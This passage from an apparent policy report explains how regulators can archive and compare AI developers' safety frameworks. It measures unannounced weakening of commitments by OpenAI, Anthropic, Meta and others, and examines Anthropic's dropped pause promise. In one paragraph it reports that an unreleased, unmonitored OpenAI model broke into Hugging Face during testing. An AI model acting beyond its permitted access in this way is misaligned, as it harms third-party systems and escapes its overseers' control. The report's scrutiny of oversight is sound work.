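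The hash does not show what changed or whether it matters. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial monitoring service, recorded different hashes for OpenAI's web page about the Frontier Governance Framework on 7 and 9 September 2026, but only the page's heading, a loading indicator and links to related content had changed. To avoid such false alarms, an authority should hash the framework file separately from the surrounding web page, and compare the plain text before asking anyone to review the change.

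It must also keep the old file, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash. If the file is lost, the hash can still be used to check a copy obtained later. For example, if Anthropic gave an investigator its December 2025 compliance framework next year, a hash recorded when the company first published it would show whether the file was the same.

Authorities need to check for changes often. xAI replaced its August 2025 framework within about two days, so someone who first visited the page a week after publication would have missed the original version. In the replacement, xAI removed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for Britain's AI Security Institute, from the organisations with which it had identified topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu did not count this change as material, but an official might still want to ask why xAI made it.

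Documents without version numbers need the same treatment. Anthropic's (2026) Frontier Safety Roadmap has a log of twelve dated entries from April to October 2026 and an archive of earlier goals. One entry concerns the constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The company had planned to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed the plan so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated text, which would usually give it longer. Anthropic logged this as a clarification, and the dated record lets readers judge whether that description is fair.

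### What outside archives already hold

An authority can start with the Watchtower, a dashboard run by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It logs edits to companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. This makes it a good source of leads, although Zhu notes that it has no defined measure of how much change goes unreported.

Zhu's own corpus is a better starting point for formal comparison. It contains 43 framework versions from twelve developers, including the nine replacement files, and records nine versions of companion documents. Each retrieved file has a plain-text copy, a hash and a note of its source. An official can download a framework from a developer's website and check whether it matches the researchers' copy.

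Zhu's method of compiling the list of versions is also worth copying. Zhu began with developers' framework pages and version histories, then consulted their announcements, and finally checked past captures in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of web pages. Zhu used other trackers to find possible versions, but never as the only evidence that a version existed. Zhu also didn't infer a missing version from a gap in the numbering. For instance, Meta's earliest framework in the corpus is labelled 1.1, but this does not prove that the company published a version 1.0.

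The corpus also shows the limits of collecting documents without legal powers. Fourteen files came from the Internet Archive, so Zhu depended on a third party having captured them in time. Zhu could not obtain three known versions, all from Anthropic's compliance framework. Naver's English text from 2024 is only a summary page, which made some commitments in the next version look new when they may not have been. The corpus ends in July 2026, so an authority would have to add later documents.

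Other collections can fill some gaps. AGORA holds the text of the first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) introduced as a "living document". Open Terms Archive has captured 56 policy texts from 12 generative-AI services twice a day since November 2025. Those texts mainly set rules for using the companies' products, but the collection suggests that checking pages twice a day is practical.

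A legal duty to file each version would be more reliable than any of these. The developer would send the authority each new version on or before the day it took effect, and the authority would return a receipt containing the file's hash. The authority could still use automated captures of the public website to check that the public had received the same text.

### Whether to require internal rules

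It is harder to decide whether a filing duty should also cover unpublished internal rules. The main reason to include them is that they are closer to what staff do. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. An official could not have learned from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework which models the company was monitoring. If OpenAI had a written internal rule on monitoring, an official who read it might have noticed the gap before the incident.

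Anthropic (2026) calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "internal guidebook" but offers regulators the compliance framework. An authority that collected only the compliance framework, which is the legally designated document, would miss the policy that the company says guides its work.

Developers have argued for limited legal duties. Anthropic wants the law to require a public framework and a summary of tests at deployment, through "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as best practice develops. It also says SB 53 ensures that companies cannot quietly abandon their safety practices. That claim is stronger for practices in Anthropic's compliance framework than for those in the policy it still calls voluntary.

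The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies now both write the standards and verify their own compliance. Filing internal rules would help with verification, since an authority could compare them with the public promises. But companies would still write both, so filing would not address the objection that they set their own standards.

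A broad filing duty can make internal documents less candid. A useful document may record that a test is unreliable, that a safeguard has a known weakness or that a senior researcher disagrees with a decision. Staff who expect an attorney general to read it have a reason to leave such things out, or to discuss them in meetings and write down only a general rule. The authority would then receive more documents with less information in them, and the company's staff would have worse instructions.

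How much this matters depends on the document. Anthropic already gives its unredacted Frontier Safety Roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. People writing for that many readers are probably already cautious, so sending the same text to a regulator in confidence should change little about how they write. The objection is much stronger for drafts, minutes and notes of disagreement, but an authority tracking a company's rules does not usually need those.

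Anthropic redacts its public roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. Those are good reasons to keep some internal rules from the public, but authorities could still have confidential access to them, as the EU's AI Office already has to signatories' frameworks.

The best compromise is probably to require developers to publish every version of their frameworks and companion documents, and to give the authority a confidential list of the internal procedures that implement them. The list would include only formally adopted procedures, with each one's title, responsible executive, adoption date and file hash. The authority could demand any document on the list and use the hash to check whether the company had altered it since listing it.

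This would spare a small office from receiving every internal edit, and a company would hand over a procedure only when the authority had a reason to ask for it. Staff would still feel some pressure to write cautiously, knowing that the authority could request the text. A company could also leave a procedure off the list, but officials could catch some omissions by checking the list against the procedures named in the public documents. For OpenAI, they could start with the incident response plan.

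## Compare two versions commitment by commitment

An official can produce a redline of two framework versions in seconds, but it may not help much. OpenAI rewrote so much of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that a redline against the 2023 version would mark most of the document, and a dropped commitment would look no different from a new heading. Zhu compares commitments instead of lines of text, then checks whether the developer told readers about each change. An authority could use the same method on any revision if it has both versions.

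### Coding each commitment

The comparison starts with a list of every commitment in the old version. Under Zhu's rules, a sentence counts as a commitment if its subject is the company or one of its named roles and it either uses a verb such as "will", "aim" or "may" or describes a practice in the present tense. "We test every model before release" is as strong as "we will test every model", because companies often write standing rules in the present tense. Definitions, descriptions of risks, other parties' duties and past test results don't count.

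The official then looks for each commitment's counterpart in the new version, meaning the passage on the same subject, even if the company has moved or reworded it. Each commitment gets one of six codes:

- **Retained:** the company made no material change.
- **Strengthened:** the commitment now demands more, covers more or applies sooner.
- **Weakened:** the commitment now demands less, covers less or applies later.
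- **Removed:** the commitment has no counterpart.
- **Relocated:** the commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.
- **Added:** the commitment appears only in the new version.

The official checks a change against six dimensions to decide whether it is material. The examples in this table come from real revisions, except the disclosure example, which is invented.

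| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the commitment cover the same models and risks? | Meta stopped covering models that only match the frontier |
| Threshold or trigger | Does it apply at the same point? | Anthropic no longer requires a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) |
| Actor | Are the same people responsible? | Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" |
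| Obligation strength | Is the company equally bound? | Google DeepMind's safety cases, its arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" in one version and "may be updated" in the next |
| Disclosure | Do the same people get the same information? | A company that published its test results now sends them only to a regulator |
| Consequence | Does the same result lead to the same action? | Meta may deploy a high-risk model with safeguards, where its earlier rule was not to release it |

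Commitments have four levels of strength. "Must", "will" and present-tense descriptions are the strongest, followed by "intend" or "aim", then "may" or "consider", and finally "recommend". Changing "will" to "aim to" is therefore material, but changing "will" to "must" is not, because both are at the strongest level.

Zhu judges changes to a list by the wording that introduces it. If a company promises to test for several risks "including" cyberattacks, each named risk is part of the promise, so deleting one is material. If the company introduces the same list with "for example", the items only illustrate the promise and can change without altering it.

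When a company tightens one part of a commitment and loosens another, Zhu codes the change as weakened and flags it as mixed. This convention raises the count of weakenings, so an authority that adopts it should report mixed changes separately.

### Checking what the developer told readers

For each material change, the official asks whether someone who had read only the revision account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta, for example, stated in its change log that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu codes the change as announced.

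Microsoft's first framework promised a discussion every six months about how to improve it, and the February 2026 version promises one at least every twelve months. In its change log, Microsoft describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the timing had changed but not that the discussions could become half as frequent. Zhu calls such a change partly announced because the company named the commitment, or the class it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change.

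A change is silent if the company published an account of what changed but did not identify that change, even by class. For example, Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision replaced its 2023 promise to pause with a statement that it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account. The revision kept a narrower promise to pause training in some cases, which Anthropic openly removed in February 2026.

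The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It has a strict and a lenient form, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The strict rate suits an official who wants to rely on the developer's account without comparing the texts. The lenient rate is more useful to someone who will compare them anyway and wants to know how often the account at least points to the right part of the document.

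### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Zhu traced 41 commitments from the 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and found that only nine were kept in the 2025 revision without material change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) described the framework as mostly dating back to 2023, which is fair for its general design but not for its individual commitments.

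OpenAI explained the revision in a twelve-item change log at the end of the new framework and in an announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Together they run to almost 2,000 words. The table compares five of the changes with OpenAI's explanation. The codes for outside access, derived models and rivals' releases come from Zhu's paper, and the other two come from applying the same rules to the published texts.

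| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's account | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" | Third parties evaluate models if OpenAI decides that deeper testing is warranted, "when available and feasible" | No mention | Silent |
| Derived models | No exemption | Models derived from one below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" | No mention | Silent |
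| Fine-tuned test versions | OpenAI tests versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse | Tests depend on expected access, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" | "Provide more detail on our capability elicitation approach" | Partly announced |
| Rivals' releases | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The announcement says "we may adjust our requirements" | Announced |
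| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | No drills | "Deprioritize safety drills" | Announced |

The commitment on outside access matters most to public authorities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made this commitment unconditionally, but did not specify who would get access or how much. The 2025 clause on third-party evaluation does not mention governments, and it applies only when OpenAI judges that a deployment needs more testing. A national testing institute that had relied on the old sentence could not have learned from the change log that the sentence had been removed. The texts don't show whether OpenAI gave governments any less access in practice.

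This case also shows why it matters to match each commitment with the right counterpart in the other version. Zhu first coded the commitment as removed, then recoded it as weakened because the clause on third-party evaluation partly replaces it. The silent revision rate is the same either way, but an official who reported that OpenAI had "deleted" outside testing would be wrong.

The exemption for derived models, which is in a footnote, covers models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning (training an existing model further), distilling (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantizing (storing the weights less precisely). It lapses if there is reason to believe the model's abilities have increased significantly. The exemption is sensible for a compressed copy of a weak model but riskier for a model fine-tuned on biology, because the company might not discover an increase without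 testing the model.

At least one human reader, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, spotted the change to fine-tuned test versions at the time. Goldman and Kahn reported that he criticised the company for dropping the tests but welcomed the update overall. The change log mentions the company's approach to elicitation, so a careful reader would know where to look, but its phrase "more detail" suggests a fuller commitment rather than a narrower one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, told readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

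The provision on rivals' releases is harder to code than it looks in the table. Zhu counts it as announced, citing item 11 of the change log. In that item, OpenAI outlines an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if a rival releases a dangerous system, but does not say that it might lower its own safeguards. Someone who read only the change log might call the change partly announced, but OpenAI also said in the announcement that its requirements could change.

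Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 32 altered existing commitments and 10 added new ones. OpenAI announced 18 of the changes, partly announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which leaves them out, is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%. Zhu also shows which kinds of change OpenAI announced.

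| | Announced | Partly announced or silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Strengthened | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Added | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 24 | 42 |

OpenAI fully announced 6 of its 10 additions but only 11 of the 30 changes that loosened or removed a commitment. This count gives every change equal weight, so ending a yearly drill counts as much as loosening the conditions for releasing a model. It also doesn't measure the quality of additions. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, for instance, Zach Stein-Perlman called the new safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

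Developers can also fail to mention a change that makes a rule stricter. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model could reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by developing exploits for previously unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet, so the strongest safeguards should apply sooner. OpenAI did not mention the new wording in its change log.

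That wording became important on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. This description closely matches the 2025 wording, but it would not satisfy a test that covered all software. Under both versions, a model can also qualify by devising novel attack strategies, so Astra might have reached Critical under the old text too.

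### Results across the industry

Zhu applied the method to 710 commitment instances in twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, and could calculate rates for the eight pairs that came with a revision account. The table's last column leaves out additions.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
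| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

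Together these revisions contain 392 material changes. Zhu found that 252 of them (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The 134 changes that were silent only on the strict reading, about a third of the total, were partly announced. In those cases, the developer directed readers to the right subject but left them to work out how the commitment had changed.

The 64% excludes the least and the most transparent revisions. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so they have no rate. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, and Zhu gave these a rate of zero because a redline shows every change. To test this, Zhu traced one of them in full and found five material changes, all marked. On the strict reading, Anthropic's written accounts of the same revision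 would have left two of the five unidentified. However, Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes in either the redline or the written accounts.

Longer accounts were not much better than short ones. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision runs to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 changes were silent on the strict reading. The strict rate tended to be lower where a developer had published more separate items, with a rank correlation of −0.58, compared with −0.24 for the number of words. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the rate always fell as the number of items rose.) With only eight revisions, neither correlation is precise. The strict rate was 61% for accounts in list form and 70% for those in ordinary prose, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

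The rate also depends on how finely an authority divides the text. Suppose a company loosens three commitments in its section on security and announces one of them. Two of the three changes are unannounced, but an authority that counts by section can treat the whole section as announced. When Zhu grouped the changes into 170 sections and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%. An official who needs to know whether a particular promise still holds should use the commitment-level figure, while the section-level figure is a better guide to whether the company's account covers the main areas of the revision.

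### Which way commitments moved

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%, or 70% without the mixed changes) weakened, removed or relocated them. Such changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. Leaving out any one developer puts the share between 67% and 78%, so no single company explains the result.

The 75% figure is the share of changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, not a measure of how much weaker frameworks became. It excludes 173 commitments that developers added, including 57 in Meta's revision. Including them lowers the share to about 48%. Neither figure shows whether frameworks became weaker overall, because some additions may make up for what a company removed elsewhere and some may be trivial. An official would have to read the additions to know.

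Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, at least on the strict reading. In the eight revisions with accounts, developers did not announce 130 of the 187 changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment (70%), compared with 28 of the 54 that strengthened one (52%). A gap at least this large would be unusual if the direction of a change did not affect whether developers announced it (p = 0.022 in Zhu's test).

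The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent (p = 0.74). Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the general subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one. The gap on the strict reading comes from partial announcements, which account for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. When developers partially announced a weakening, they mentioned that a class of commitments had changed but didn't say that the commitments had become weaker.

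Even the strict result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The test treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and a change log. Zhu makes this objection to the same kind of test when comparing lists with prose. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons rest on very few cases, such as OpenAI's two strengthenings. If direction made no difference, a split of seven to one or more uneven would occur about 7% of the time. An authority could treat the result as a good reason to check for unannounced weakenings, but not as proof that companies hide them.

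### Before and after SB 53

For the three revisions with accounts before SB 53's justification duty began on 1 January 2026, the strict silent revision rate was 60% (92 of 153 changes). For the five such revisions after that date, it was 67% (160 of 239). The rate did not fall immediately after the duty began, but these figures can't show that the duty had no effect or raised the rate.

Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. Of the two developers in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Anthropic's February 2026 revision accounts for more than a third of the later changes, but it concerns the company's voluntary policy, not its compliance framework. Legal duties also applied to part of the earlier group, since Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision came after the EU's rules took effect.

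A general justification may be enough to satisfy SB 53, so the rate could also stay the same even if every company obeyed the law. Finding out whether a duty to list changes works better would require examining more revisions, preferably from the same companies before and after the duty began.

### How reliable the coding is

Zhu, the study's only author, designed the measure, wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. A Claude model did the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 of them and changing one. Another 2,130 checks confirmed that the quotations match the source documents, which makes the evidence easy to verify but does not show that the codes are right.

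Using Claude creates a conflict of interest because its maker, Anthropic, wrote 165 of the 392 material changes behind the main rates. If Claude's coding was biased towards Anthropic, the company's changes might look better announced than they were. They do have a slightly lower strict rate, 62% compared with 66% for the other developers, but the difference is small and could have other causes. Leaving Anthropic out would barely change the overall rate, but it would not reveal a bias that affected the coding of every company. The other models Zhu used to check the codes were also Claude models.

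The coders agreed well on what had changed but much less on what the developer had announced. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, and Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The models' agreement with Zhu was at least 0.94 on whether a change was material and at least 0.92 on which of the six codes applied. It was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced a change, below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

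Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, as with OpenAI's provision on rivals' releases. Coders may differ on whether a general line in a change log is enough, depending on how much detail they expect. On the sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's, so changing the coder moved it by 3 to 6 points.

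Changing how coders applied the rules had a much larger effect on the lenient rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate counts both groups together, so it only fell from 67% to 64%. The revisions reduced the silence the study reports, so they do not suggest that Zhu was steering towards a dramatic result. But an authority shouldn't compare its own lenient rate with Zhu's unless it follows the final rules closely.

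The sample is also small. Apart from the redlined revisions, Zhu did not trace two revisions that had accounts, Anthropic's of March 2025 and Google DeepMind's first. There is no comparable figure for other industries, such as banking or drug manufacturing, so the study can't show whether 64% is high for a document that a company writes and revises itself. The study measures what readers can learn from an account, not why a company left something out. The people who write a change log may remember the new features better than the old promises they replaced.

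Some of the evidence does not depend on AI coders. Stelling and colleagues had compared versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks by hand, and Zhu used several of their examples to set the coding rules. Anyone can check an individual finding, such as OpenAI's lost commitment on outside access, by reading the two passages and the change log. Officials can therefore cite a specific change with much more confidence than the overall rate.

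### What an authority could repeat cheaply

The easiest useful step would be to add the human check that the study lacks. Zhu has released the fifty commitments that the additional models coded, along with the rules and the developers' accounts. Two officials could code the commitments separately, without seeing the existing answers, then compare their results with each other and with Zhu's. This would probably take a few days. If the officials could not agree on which changes were announced, the authority would need clearer rules before publishing any rates.

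Coding a new revision is a manageable job too. OpenAI's two versions total 48 pages and contain about 50 different commitments, including the additions. An authority that oversees a dozen developers might have ten or so revisions a year to compare, and many of these would be small. It could keep the work reliable in the following ways:

1. List the commitments in each current framework now, before the developer revises it. The coders then can't choose what to count after seeing the changes.
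2. Use an AI model to suggest counterparts, but not one made by the developer under review. A person should read both passages for every change.
3. Have two people separately decide which changes the developer announced, since this is where coders disagree most.
4. Publish the old and new text of each material change, with the counts behind both rates.
5. Let the developer correct factual errors before publication, for example by pointing to a counterpart that the coders missed.

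An authority could try this with OpenAI's framework, which the company is now rewriting. It could list the commitments in the April 2025 version today and compare them with the new version when it appears. The EU's AI Office is especially well placed to do this because it already receives each signatory's updates and changelogs. Officials in California could use the public texts, although redactions might hide some changes.

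If time is short, officials could start with the commitments on thresholds, consequences, outside testing and disclosure, which determine when a company must act and who can check. This would miss changes to governance, where Zhu found the highest strict rate of any category (78%). A partial count is still useful if the authority covers the same categories each time and does not present the result as a rate for the whole framework.

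The authority should be careful about making either rate a target. A developer could reduce its lenient rate by adding a line such as "we updated our thresholds and testing procedures" to its change log. Many silent changes would then count as partly announced, but readers would still not know which commitments had weakened.

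## Require developers to list and explain each change

Officials can find the material changes in a revision by comparing the texts, but this takes days and doesn't show why the developer made each change. The developer already knows what it changed and why, so Zhu proposes that the law require an enumeration, a list of every material change and its direction that readers can check against the text. The law also needs a standard for the explanations, because a developer can justify a revision at length and still leave most of the changes unexplained.

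### What readers learn from each form of account

| Form | Example | Reasons given | Can readers find every material change? | Direction given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | xAI, all four revisions | No | Only by comparing the texts themselves | No |
| Announcement | Anthropic, February 2026 | Usually | No | For the main changes |
| Changelog | OpenAI, April 2025 | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
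| Redline | Anthropic, April 2026 | No | Yes, mixed in with editorial edits | No |
| Enumeration | No developer yet | Only if the law also requires them | Yes | Yes |

A company can give a reason for a change without revealing what the change was. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", according to the changelog, which Zhu reproduces. Anthropic named the section and said that the revision affected all four risk categories, but it did not state the old tiers, the new tiers or whether it would now act earlier or later than before. Outsiders can't work this out because the earlier text is no longer on the company's portal.

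The same sentence could justify a stricter tier or a looser one. Any duty to give reasons will produce boilerplate, and this example suggests a simple test for it. A reason doesn't explain a change if it would make equal sense for the opposite change.

A redline has the opposite weakness, because it marks editorial and material changes alike. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the one that Zhu traced in full, has 15 marked passages. Six are editorial, such as the new date and version number, and readers had to separate them from the nine that made up the material changes. The two changes whose direction Anthropic never stated concerned how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports and which internal models those reports must cover.

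Redlines also work badly for complete rewrites such as OpenAI's. If a company moves a commitment into another document, a redline of the framework shows only a deletion. And as long as redlines are voluntary, companies can choose which revisions to publish them for. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

Zhu would accept a redline as meeting the proposed duty. That seems too lenient, because readers would still have to work out the importance and direction of every edit. But a redline takes almost no effort to produce and is hard to fake, so the law should require one alongside the list. Readers could then check whether the company had left anything off the list.

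### The pause commitment before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 revision shows how much a long explanation can achieve without a list of changes. Under version 2.2, the company promised to monitor a model's abilities during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and to pause if they reached the level that required its ASL-3 security standard, until that standard was in place. (ASL-3 is a set of safeguards aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons.) More broadly, Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund read this promise as implying a pause whenever the company believed the risks were unacceptably high.

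In 2023, the promise already had an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The changelog for that revision, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has eleven labelled items, none of which mentions the wider exception.

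Version 3.0 replaced the pause with promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
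- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at comparable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these guarantees a delay when a single careless competitor is close behind, the situation Anthropic was most worried about. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections but gave up promises about future models, including a promise of security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights. That standard now appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

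### Anthropic's reasons and the dispute over them

In the policy, Anthropic gives competition as the main reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic adds that the evidence about risk has been more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. An extensive laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and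 other companies to act, but says that uncertain results are a weak argument for action. It also says that government action has been slow, and that no company could meet some of the higher security standards alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who had explained if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. One argument for the revision, as Williams and Freund explain it, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure but did not think it had led the company to unreasonable conclusions. He also argued that companies rarely know enough about the future to choose rigid commitments well.

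Williams and Freund were initially critical but became more favourable. They agree that the competition problem is real and prefer an openly explained retreat to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparent risk reporting but was concerned that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never trigger a warning.

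In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. He objects that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to trust or work for the company. From now on, he writes, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He also points out that the old exception applied when a competitor reached a dangerous threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first to reach it.

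Mowshowitz quotes differing replies from Anthropic staff. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it had made a U-turn and said that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Drake Thomas said that no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was. But he conceded that the early text and many employees' statements had made the promises sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of the company's sharpest critics, agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thought people should still hold the company to account.

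A list of changes would help with only one of the two disagreements here. No disclosure rule can settle the other, which is about whether a pause by one company would do any good, because that depends on how others would react. Williams and Freund think such a pause would have been a credible signal that could have prompted wider action, while Karnofsky expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

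The argument over whether Anthropic broke a promise is different, because it depends partly on how firm the promise was. A list of changes in October 2024 would have included the old and new exceptions, quoted side by side, with the change labeled as a weakening. People deciding whether to rely on the promise to pause would have had that information sixteen months before the company dropped the promise.

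### What the explanation left out

Thomas asked critics to examine the rest of the new policy and predicted that they would miss three significant problems he could already see. This was reasonable, because people can only argue about changes they know of. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions in its changelog. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, describing the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and linking to the announcement.

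The announcement covers the pause, the new reports and the new safety goals. Readers would have had to compare the texts to discover several other changes:

- **Capabilities under investigation.** Anthropic had promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its basic standard. Zhu found no mention of its removal.
- **Risk categories.** The company removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy, and suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic.
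- **Automated research.** The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. At that point, the company would have written a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 has only a higher threshold and no longer promises that case.
- **Deleting weights.** Under version 2.2, Anthropic would in some circumstances have deleted a model's weights if it could not secure them. Zhu counts the removal as announced, because the company said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Few readers would guess from that phrase that a promise to delete weights had gone.

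The first two omissions may be connected. Cyber operations had never been a formal risk category, but the old policy named them as a capability under "active assessment", so they may have disappeared along with the list. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving them out, but officials would have had good cause to ask about it, because about six months later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capabilities.

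### What an adequate reason contains

A company should have to explain every commitment it weakens, removes or moves to another document. The table lists five things an adequate explanation would contain and compares them with what Anthropic published, in its policy and announcement, about the pause.

| Element | What the developer should state | What Anthropic published about the pause |
|---|---|---|
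| Evidence | The test result, incident or experience behind the change, with its date | Ambiguous biology results, slow regulation and a competitive situation that had not yet arisen |
| Alternatives | Other options it considered, and why it rejected them | It rejected defining the higher safeguards so that compliance was easy; it did not discuss keeping the pause and relying on the exception |
| Effect on risk | Which models or uses the company will now treat differently, and what that does to the risk | It argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, but gave no estimate for its own models |
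| Compensating measures | What the company added in return, and whether it is binding | Regular Risk Reports, outside review in some cases and a roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Approval | Who approved the change, and when | The policy requires board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust; the company gave no date |

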